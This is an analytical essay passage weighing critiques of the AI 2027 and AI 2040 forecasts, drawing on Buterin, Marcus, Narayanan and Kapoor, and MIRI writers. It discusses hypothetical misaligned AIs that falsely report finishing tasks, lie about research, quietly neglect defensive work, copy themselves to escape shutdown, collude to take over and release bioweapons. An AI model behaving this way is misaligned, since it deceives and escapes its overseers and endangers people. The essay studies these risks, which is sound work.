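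Unlike a forecast, a recommendation such as Plan A doesn't need to be likely, but it's a bad plan if it only works when every step succeeds. Hobbhahn's first reaction was along these lines, and Tyler John, another reader whom Zvi quotes, still wanted "more nimble plans". Greenblatt answers that Plan A still provides much of its benefit if governments carry it out partially or badly, because verification and strong transparency accomplish a lot by themselves. If he is right, most of the objection fails. The story can't settle whether he is, because it mainly shows the plan going well.

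### Prediction mixed with wish

According to Zvi's summary of "Selective Optimism", Ngo called Plan A an optimistic forecast in which readers can't easily tell which parts the authors want people to aim for and which they included for realism. A LessWrong reader likewise could not tell whether the authors really expected many democracies to influence the consortium that runs the agreement, since China would presumably object to the possibility of being outvoted. The news site Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

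Séb Krier's first objection was similar but broader. He dislikes scenarios because they fix certain assumptions that everyone then has to argue within, and he thinks it isn't hard to design one that favours a particular outcome. He also objects that they mix description, prediction and recommendation, and that their detail can make them seem more coherent than they are.

The authors replied that a coherent scenario is very difficult to write, and that they often had to drop ideas they liked because they contradicted something else in the plan. This doesn't quite answer Krier. Consistency rules out some stories, but a writer can still choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want, and a consistent story can be wrong from the start.

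The authors mostly conceded the criticism that they had mixed prediction with recommendation. They wished they had done better, and called the problem an inherent difficulty of the format. Their supplement "Plan A Assumptions" is partly an attempt to separate the two, and Larsen referred Ngo to a supplement of this kind. Zvi saw no good solution, since a story has to follow one path and balance realism against hope, but he thought that never telling such stories would be far worse.

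Ngo's objection is much stronger against *AI 2040* than against *AI 2027*. The main story of *AI 2027* was meant as a prediction throughout, so a reader who finds a step implausible can say so. The same complaint about Plan A can often be answered by saying that the step describes what should happen. A supplement helps only the people who open it. Labels in the text itself, marking each major decision as a hope or an expectation, would help more readers, though they would make the story duller.

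### Whether to plan so far ahead

Krier's second objection was to having a big plan at all. He argued that governments usually draft strategies that leave them plenty of options. In his view, a step-by-step guide worked out from first principles might suit a narrow question, but for something as large as AI and the economy it resembles the worst kinds of central planning. He preferred trial and error, with precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. As evidence that this works, he noted that AI companies, academics and nonprofits were already developing many of the measures in Plan A, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities.

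The authors answered with Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. The Allies' plans for the Normandy landings quickly diverged from events, as the planners knew they would, but nobody could have coordinated the invasion without them. The authors also claimed that Plan A was the option that allowed trial and error, because it would give people about ten more years to experiment with AIs and regulations before superintelligence, while the alternatives would allow a few months at most. They saw it as a further advantage that people were already building parts of the plan.

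One commenter on the reply thought the authors were calling some ordinary disagreements misrepresentations. Compulsory transparency might well give policymakers more room to experiment, but it is a very large change to make at the start, and someone could reasonably think it settles too much in advance. Another commenter found the whole reply too angry and thought better of Krier after reading it.

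Whether governments can learn by trial and error, without an agreement to give them more time, depends largely on how fast AI improves. They can if it takes decades to get from today's systems to superintelligence, but not if it takes months, and Krier's approach needs to explain what happens in that case. Zvi made the weaker point, which is hard to dispute, that even people who intend to muddle through should work out their next options. Krier's objection doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, which recommends no plan, and it applies to a long policy paper as much as to a story.

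### Guesswork and the look of precision

Alexander wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that many readers had missed the research supplements, which he said turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. Lunt, who posted a rival set of predictions on LessWrong, thought the supplements were the problem. The scenario's front page cites trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback, and links to 193 pages of material. Lunt looked into the timelines and takeoff forecasts and found mostly guesses, combined mathematically. Lunt accepted guessing but objected to making the guesses look so much like serious academic work.

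Lifland agreed that the takeoff forecast was based on guesswork. He thought both forecasts should probably have had stronger disclaimers, or at least summaries that made the amount of guesswork clearer. He drafted one, in which he wrote that the timelines forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and asked what Lunt thought of it. But he did not consider the guesses arbitrary, because the team had spent more time on these questions than almost anyone, had used surveys for some of the estimates, and had something of a track record. He considered the forecasts among the best available.

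Lunt replied that more disclaimers wouldn't help, because most people never reach the supplements and the document's precise appearance contradicts any disclaimers. Lunt also didn't accept that hours of work or a background at OpenAI made the team's guesses better than anyone else's. Lunt probably goes too far on this last point. LeCompte summarises Tetlock as finding that political experts barely beat chance, which supports Lunt's general suspicion, but also that some kinds of forecaster consistently beat others. Whether Kokotajlo's team is among the better ones depends on its record.

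Lifland also said the document would have looked more academic without the story. Lunt agreed that the story looked less academic than the research pages, but still thought it made the authors sound more certain than they were. Dropping the story would have made the document look more academic but not less certain, because a plain technical report with the same guesses and graphs would have looked at least as precise. Other critics found errors in the timeline model, which no disclaimer could have fixed.

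*AI 2040* has the same weakness where it gives exact figures for things nobody can know yet, such as the size of the Citizen's Dividend in 2035. But readers can reject those figures and still favour the agreement, whereas rejecting the dates in *AI 2027* means rejecting a large part of what it claims.

### The year in the title

Lunt had a more practical worry about the 2027 date. He thought that if 2028 arrived and nothing like the scenario had happened, people might regard all work on AI alignment the way they regarded the 2012 apocalypse in 2013. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern. He said the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at the start, or taken the time to move the story to a later year once Kokotajlo's median had changed to 2028. But another comment from the team said that the scenario was obviously not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027, and that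 the website had made this clear.

The team invited comments on the name of its next scenario before publishing it, then put another year in the title. Ngo recommended removing all the dates because people would focus on 2040 instead of the details, which he thought were the valuable part. Zvi disagreed because he expected critics to object first to the lack of dates, and he thought they would be right.

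Zvi's answer is a good defence of dates in the text, which make the story checkable and force the authors to decide what happens first, but a weaker defence of a date in the title. *AI 2040* could have kept every date in its text and appeared as *Plan A*. Someone who sees only the current title could easily think the authors expect superintelligence in 2040, when they expect it around 2030 unless governments act.

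A forecast can also influence the people it describes. Sun asked Kokotajlo whether *AI 2027* might help to bring about the future he fears. He was not much worried that AIs would learn to seize power by reading it, since any AI that would do so for that reason is unsafe anyway. He worried more that companies would use the scenario to raise money, or cite the race with China as a reason to cut corners on safety, and said this kept him up at night a bit. In his defence, he said that the companies would otherwise find some other justification, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. *Plan A* is meant to be imitated, so the danger is that a government adopts the parts it likes, such as monitoring data centres, and leaves out the transparency that is supposed to keep the monitoring in check.

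## Critics who do not expect superintelligence soon

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which became its best-known rival. They had written it for a symposium, so the timing was a coincidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

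The word "normal" has confused some readers. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly, and that they don't expect those advances to stall. They therefore found it strange that OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many people in 2025, had won them new supporters.

### How a new method reaches the economy

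Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages, each with its own obstacles. The table follows *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk Narayanan gave at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
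| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last few hard cases |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Prospect cites its authors' research on hospitals, where systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use. Even when a product works, institutions may have to change before they can use it. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

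Narayanan's favourite example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan doubts the reason is that radiologists still beat AI at some particular task, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

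Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption lags behind capability and also limits what developers can build, so a company couldn't build superintelligence in its data centres and let the world catch up later. Models have already learned most of what the internet can teach them, so they now have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over many years of unusual situations on real roads. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, each round of AI progress therefore has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

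This argument is strong for medicine or law but weaker for AI research, the work that matters most in *AI 2027*. An AI company can run code and test training methods in-house, and, like OpenBrain, it can adopt its own models at once. Second Thoughts also mentions the possibility that an AI trained to superhuman level at coding would acquire general skills that let it learn other work with little feedback. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

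The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. Narayanan cited an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.1% to 0.9%. He and Kapoor also pointed out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its slower "thinking" models on any given day, nearly a year after their release. One reader of AI as Normal Technology accepted several of their points about misleading statistics but thought they were underestimating diffusion, because AI revenue was growing about as fast as any on record.

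The figure for thinking models became outdated when GPT-5 began choosing automatically between fast and slow models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that this dramatically raised the use of thinking. A developer had removed one obstacle to adoption with a single product update. Reorganising a hospital is much harder, but the episode weakens the assumption that users are always the ones who have to adapt.

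### Whether intelligence becomes power

Their second argument would apply even if an AI company did automate its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most limits on what an AI can achieve lie outside the AI, in missing data, slow experiments and other people's decisions, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They also reject the idea that human ability is a fixed biological level that machines will soon pass, because people become more capable as their tools, including AI, improve.

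Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human performance. In chess, people are limited by how much they can compute, and machines beat them easily, but he believes most tasks aren't like chess. In medical research, people are limited by knowledge that nobody has yet, and someone has to run trials to get it. In writing, he thinks the limit is in the task itself, so there may be little room to be vastly better than a good human.

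Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans to forecast as well as possible, so there was no reason to think they had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this missed their point, because they were comparing AI with modern forecasters who have polls, training and computers. They thought teams of such forecasters were already close to the lowest possible error.

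*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, treats both predictions as already falsified or soon to be. Recent evidence does count against the prediction about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity. But donors may be glad they gave, so the donation result doesn't quite show that AI can persuade people to act against their interests.

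The broader thesis is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked what would refute the thesis if fast and slow diffusion, and large and small harms, could all count as normal. Their partial answer is that they are more likely to be wrong if AIs begin to improve themselves recursively. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, the writer understands Narayanan to expect something very like AGI to arrive gradually over the next few decades and take over much human work, and thinks "normal" is the wrong word for that.

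### What the two sides signed

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

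Most of the agreement depends on the signatories' definition of "strong AGI", which is AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that as AIs take over some parts of AI research, other parts will hold the research back, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor would regard its arrival in that time as a failure of their framework.

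All the signatories thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would probably still look much as it did in 2025. The three *AI 2027* signatories agreed "only barely". Their median forecasts were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, two to four years later than their medians when they published the scenario. Alexander, who didn't sign, gave 25% odds of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

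The signatories thought AIs might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none of them would be very surprised if an AI in late 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but an AI might get lost on the airline's website, fail to book a flight and then falsely report that it had booked one.

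On policy, they agreed that:

- Nobody has solved alignment, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Companies should have to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits and better protection for whistleblowers.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow AI development.
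- Wider use of AI in the economy is generally good.
- Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

They left several large disagreements in place.

| Question | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where would strong AGI come from? | AI companies automating AI research | A long feedback loop with the real world |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close that automation is | Little about whether AI can do the job |
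| When will AIs stop failing at simple errands? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| How can people control very advanced AI? | Only by solving alignment, because other controls will fail | Mostly by other controls, though alignment helps |

The prediction about benchmarks has held up so far. The statement included ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive environments that had not fully launched at the time. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup in September 2026, and 99.9% in one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Both sides had signed the prediction, so the result doesn't favour either, but it means that low scores on the tests of 2025 are no longer a good reason to expect slow progress.

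### Marcus on reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has for years criticised language models for making errors that no competent person would make. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science", although he approved of its aim of getting people to act.

The first of his two main technical objections was that reliability takes much longer than developers promise. People told him in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 that models would stop making things up within months. When he wrote in 2025, driverless cars operated in about ten of the world's roughly 20,000 cities, and models still made things up. He therefore doubted that the stumbling agents of mid-2025 would be great at AI research by the end of that year, as *AI 2027* described, and every later date in the scenario depended on their reaching that point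 on time.

The second objection was that Kokotajlo and colleagues never explain how each AI gets built. Agent-2 improves by training on data that other copies of Agent-2 produce. Marcus accepted that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but argued that nobody knows how to produce and check such data about a drone war between India and Pakistan, or the effects of a 30% tariff. Developers of driverless cars had trained their systems on artificial data for about a decade without solving autonomous driving.

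He also estimated the odds of the whole scenario at about 4 in 100 billion, assuming that it required eight independent events, each with a 5% chance. The result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure. If each event had a 50% chance, the odds would be 1 in 256.

A small gain in reliability can suddenly make much longer tasks feasible. If an AI gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long, 693 steps, though a user would barely notice the improvement in a short conversation.

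Something like this seems to have happened since. In May 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, told alarmed readers to look at what the graph does and doesn't show. He has a point, because a model that fails half the time on a two-day task is not a dependable employee. But in 2025 he argued that errors would keep agents in a "just a demo" phase for years, which now looks too pessimistic about software.

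He and others still dispute what test results mean. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who claim AGI is already here confuse benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. *Against credulous AI hype* adds that most benchmarks lack research to establish that they measure the ability in question. Records of what AIs do at work could answer this objection in a way that better scores can't.

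When Kokotajlo acknowledged later timelines, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. By the time of *AI 2040*, however, Kokotajlo's median had returned to 2028, so the two no longer agreed.

Marcus has also backed his view with a bet against Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten demanding tasks they agreed on by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet only makes financial sense for Brundage if he is at least 91% confident of winning.

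### Lunt's forecast for the end of 2027

Other critics focused on the date. Lee (2025), in *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, told readers there would be no "fast takeoff" in 2027 and recommended other people's articles instead of analysing the scenario himself. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Even God Can't Skip the Bureaucrats* accepted much of the scenario's first half but doubted the events it described from 2027 onward.

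Lunt (2025) published an alternative forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt expects that by the end of 2027, AI will not be meaningfully improving itself, outperforming most programmers or running companies, and people will broadly acknowledge that language models have reached a plateau. Lunt also expects that AIs will stay on task much longer and beat many video games they haven't played before, but still won't write clever prose or produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. AI companions and low-quality articles will spread. Lunt guessed that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2050, but called the guess essentially worthless.

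In his reply, Lifland agreed with most of the list as a description of the median case, since *AI 2027* had been roughly his 80th-percentile scenario for speed. He disagreed about the plateau, and thought AI might already be able to tell new funny jokes.

Lunt expects a plateau because Lunt thinks language models, as they are built, can do only shallow thinking, which includes recall and any step-by-step reasoning. Lunt distinguishes this from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind searches many paths at once and finds a new connection. GPT-3, from 2020, passes each word or part of a word through 96 layers of computation, so it can't solve a problem in one pass if the solution needs more than 96 steps in sequence. Newer models get around this by writing out their reasoning. Lunt compares them to a person who has to stop every ten seconds, write down one word and forget everything else.

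The comparison is too harsh. When a language model chooses its next word, it can also use internal results it computed for earlier words, so it loses much less information than Lunt's imaginary person. Recent results in mathematics are a bigger problem for Lunt's theory. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. If even a modest share of the results are correct and new, either written reasoning is enough for deep thinking or research mathematics needs less deep thinking than Lunt supposed. Lunt could still answer, as Marcus might, that mathematics is unusually easy to check.

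### Diminishing returns to research

An intelligence explosion driven by software alone requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come at least as quickly. Ramez Naam doubts that this would happen. In a 2014 essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, he supposed that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI with an intelligence of 2 could then do two units of work, enough to design a mind with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70% of its own.

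This version assumes that the AI starts from nothing, when it would really build on its existing design. Suppose instead that work accumulates, that reaching intelligence N takes N² units of work in total, and that an AI of intelligence N does N units per month. Its intelligence then rises at a steady half a unit per month, indefinitely. If the total work needed is proportional to N, growth is exponential. If it rises more slowly than N, progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it. The dispute is therefore about how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly the researchers improve.

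Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to the next milestone would take human researchers 19 years. Their scenario moves much faster because they expected the progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up research, to have reached 25 by then and to keep rising. Someone who accepts the 19-year estimate but thinks the multiplier would stay at 5, its value for the superhuman coder, would expect that step alone to take almost four years.

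AIs are doing more of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. This weakens the claim that self-improvement is far off. It doesn't refute Naam, because the share of research that AIs do is little evidence of how much each additional unit of research achieves.

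### Chips, power and experiments

Some programmers on Hacker News expected shortages of electricity and chips to slow AI development. In the supplement on computing power, Dean instead assumed that the world's total AI computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, or roughly tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Each year, manufacturers would make 1.65 times as many chips, and each chip would be 1.35 times as efficient.

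Spending has kept up so far. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 1.77 times the previous year's total, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of that covers buildings, power equipment and higher prices rather than additional chips. Electricity supply hasn't stopped the build-out either. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is nearly half the 2 gigawatts that OpenBrain's entire network draws in late 2025 in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

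The objection that nobody could build on this scale is therefore weaker, though the supplement's forecast depends on the same growth continuing through 2027. Building more data centres doesn't answer joshjob42's question of how much computing power each artificial researcher would need.

The objection about experiments remains partly unanswered. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast programmers would make the project only five times faster. The fourfold speed-up from *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder is consistent with this limit, but the roughly fiftyfold pace of September 2027 is much harder to reach. OpenBrain's AIs would have to choose experiments so well that they need far fewer of them, or learn from small experiments what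 now takes large ones.

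## Critics who expect very capable AI but a different outcome

Other critics accept that AI may soon outperform people at almost everything but disagree with the AI Futures Project about what would happen next. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, thinks people could defend themselves much better than the project assumes. Two writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the project is too hopeful, and some readers doubt that Plan A's limit on AI capabilities could last.

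### Buterin on what defenders would have

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) mostly set aside the argument about dates. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, and pointed out that if time horizons kept doubling every seven months, AIs could do a whole human career's work unaided by the mid-2030s. METR's more recent figures would bring that forward. If time horizons start at 16 hours in the spring of 2026 and double every four months, they reach a 40-year career, or about 80,000 working hours, around the middle of 2030. The difference matters because Buterin says his arguments get stronger the more time people have.

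Buterin objects to how new technology is distributed in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The leading AIs gain almost godlike powers within about two years, while everyone else's ability to protect themselves stays roughly where it was. Yet by 2029 the same world has cures for cancer and ageing, and can upload human minds to computers. He finds it hard to believe that such a world couldn't defend itself against germs.

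In AI 2027, Consensus-1, the AI that controls the world by mid-2030, releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors. Buterin lists defences that people are already developing: filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps to clean indoor air, sensors that detect infection within hours, machines that detect unknown viruses in the environment, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

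Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing that by 10, the low end of Buterin's range, still leaves more than one new infection per case, so the outbreak would keep growing. Dividing it by 18 leaves one or fewer, and the outbreak would die out. These are rough guesses about natural diseases, and an AI designing a weapon would know about the filters. But Buterin doesn't need the defence to be perfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position has a good reason not to risk an attack that is likely to fail even partly. He admits that these measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

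Buterin is more optimistic about computer security than most experts, as he acknowledges. He argues that if only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, the attacker will do a lot of damage, but once everyone has one, developers can run it before they release a program, leaving attackers with the same tool nothing to exploit. He expects bugs to survive in unimportant software, and where people can't say exactly what they want a program to do, but not in the systems that keep people alive. Part of his evidence is weak because it is a trend in bug rates from an AI-generated survey. His argument from the scenario's own premises is better. He says that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't produce secure code, superintelligence is much less powerful than the authors imagine.

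The last danger is that the AI persuades people not to defend themselves. Buterin wants people to have loyal AIs that run on their own devices, so that anyone facing a super-persuader has an almost equally clever adviser. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours. He doubts that everyone could have such an adviser by 2027, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and some company staff did.

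All of this holds only if Consensus-1 does not already run everyone's police and sensors, cannot hack them all at once, and does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

### What follows for a single leader

Buterin thinks everyone could be less safe if a well-meaning company or country gets far ahead in AI and stays there, which is what some people who worry about AI recommend. He argues that defence is hopeless mainly when one actor is far ahead, and that nobody else can resist that actor's AI if it turns out to be misaligned. He therefore wants other people to have AI not far behind the best, thinks hostility to openly released models has become riskier, and advises against joining a leading company to help it win. The slowdown ending doesn't reassure him either, because humanity's survival still depends on one superintelligence staying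 aligned.

He would still slow superintelligence down, because he says ten years is safer than three and thirty is safer than ten. He prefers to do this through a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no exemption for the military, since he considers actors close to the military the main source of risk. Beyond that, he would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", which means making people harder to hurt instead of watching everyone for signs of an attack.

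### Why the second-best AI might not help

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it in comments. He agreed with a surprising amount of it, including its warnings against a single dominant AI and blanket hostility to open models. He also thought a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, which the team had kept simple and short.

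He saw no contradiction in a world that can cure ageing but can't defend itself. As he imagined it, the leading companies spend 2028 buying, partnering with or crushing their rivals, so nearly all the major inventions of 2028 and 2029 come from AIs that share the same misaligned goals. He acknowledged that the team had probably not written this down. Buterin had found a real gap, because the race ending doesn't explain why the world's second-best AI doesn't help.

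In most of his answers, Kokotajlo argued that someone has to build the filters, the secure code and the loyal advisers, and in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal. An honest rival would also have to be close behind, and he thought even six months was probably too far. *AI 2027* gives some idea why. In September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, and at that pace a rival six months behind is missing about 26 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected making an AI safe to delay a company by more than three months.

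Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought six months would matter much less than this, because building factories and replacing ventilation systems takes years no matter who designs them. He has a point about the physical defences, but software has no such delay, and a defender who loses control of the computers running the sensors also loses the use of the sensors.

Davidson also doubted that a misaligned AI could quietly refuse to work on defence. He argued that OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI could do far more to prevent a concentration of power, and that outside experts could easily list what it leaves undone, but nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions. He thought OpenBrain's AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive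 projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden objected that a company's whole staff has much more influence over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that it would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but in his scenario the leadership trusts it.

Having several competing AIs doesn't guarantee safety either. Finnveden thought that if all of them were misaligned, they might overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson answered that any one of them could betray the plot in return for a reward, and that people have courts and contracts to make the promise of a reward credible. They didn't settle this in the thread, though Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, while people might never offer any.

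Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, objected to the general idea that defences keep up with threats. He said chatbots had drawn some people into delusions, and asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it and why nobody had built it beforehand. The objection is a problem for Buterin, who has shown fairly well that people could build good defences but not that they would do it in time.

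Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the loyal advisers and when, but said he hoped to be wrong. A reader, shanzson, took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a scenario inspired by Buterin's essay. Like Buterin, shanzson thought people may be underestimating humanity's ability to coordinate and defend itself.

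### Too smooth and too hopeful

MIRI published Max Harms's *Thoughts on AI 2027* as his personal view. He agrees with Kokotajlo and colleagues that AI will probably kill or disempower everyone within a few years. But he calls their scenario "unrealistically smooth" because nothing unexpected gets in the way. In reality, he says, there are surprises such as a president putting tariffs on chips, a war starting over Taiwan, or somebody discovering that an important chief executive is a criminal.

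Such surprises can delay AI much more than they can speed it up, so Harms put the most likely year for humans to lose control at 2028 and the median at around 2030 or 2031. He predicted that people would look back on the scenario and say it was too fast, and he thought this was unavoidable.

Harms finds the slowdown ending too hopeful and says it contains "wildly optimistic miracles". In that ending, Agent-4 stays in its data centre until the committee shuts it down. Harms expects an AI that clever to have read *AI 2027* and prepared for a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere and perhaps campaigning for legal personhood. Someone defending the scenario replied that trying to escape would be riskier for Agent-4 than staying, because people would crack down much harder on an AI they caught escaping than on one they caught lying about its research.

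Harms also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment seriously. Leaders are used to managing people, he argues, so they would probably ask for better supervision when the AI needed a fundamentally different design. If one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, enthusiasts would take the models to a third country and continue there. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that one would be extremely hard to achieve. He acknowledges that the slowdown ending isn't meant to be realistic, so his criticism is mostly a warning to readers who found it comforting.

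*AI 2027* has a single company in front. Harms considers it "very wrong" to give that company a lead of three months or more, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together and researchers keep moving between them. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that the race was closer than he had realised, though he still thought one company might get a couple of months ahead again. A close race would help Buterin's argument, in which defenders need the companies to be close rivals. Harms sees it as bad news because it leaves no company with time to stop and fix its AI.

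He doesn't think a superintelligence would need a biological weapon either, and expects it to gradually replace people with more efficient tools. Abram Demski, commenting on Buterin's essay, similarly thought it would find a better method than any we can think of. That may well be true, but it won't satisfy someone who has explained how to block the method in the story, because if the attack can always be something nobody has thought of, no defence could count as evidence of safety.

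Harms and Buterin do agree about time. Harms thinks humanity will probably be safe if it reaches 2050 without handing control to AI or causing some other disaster.

### Soares and the case for a shutdown

Plan A is meant to provide some of that time, but Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that it would work as written. His main reason, as quoted by Zvi, is that people who study alignment with the help of AIs will probably converge on wrong answers. He suspects the right answer is that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods and that humanity should back off, but he doesn't expect people to listen. He still says that attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal", because an especially competent and lucky humanity might notice the warning signs and switch to Plan S, the full shutdown.

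He questions the use of guarded AIs for alignment research, which is supposed to justify the plan's risks. This approach only works if people can tell a correct solution from a convincing one. A reader raised a related worry in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, asking how the AIs in the story had become good enough at philosophy to answer moral questions on humanity's behalf. One of the authors agreed that this might be very difficult, called it a big concern and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

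hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes the authors' own advice for choosing between the plans. Plan S is better if the agreement would be stable and if more capable AIs would add little to safety or too much danger, and Plan A is better if the agreement is shaky and those AIs are both helpful and safe. Soares disagrees with the authors mainly about the second half of that test.

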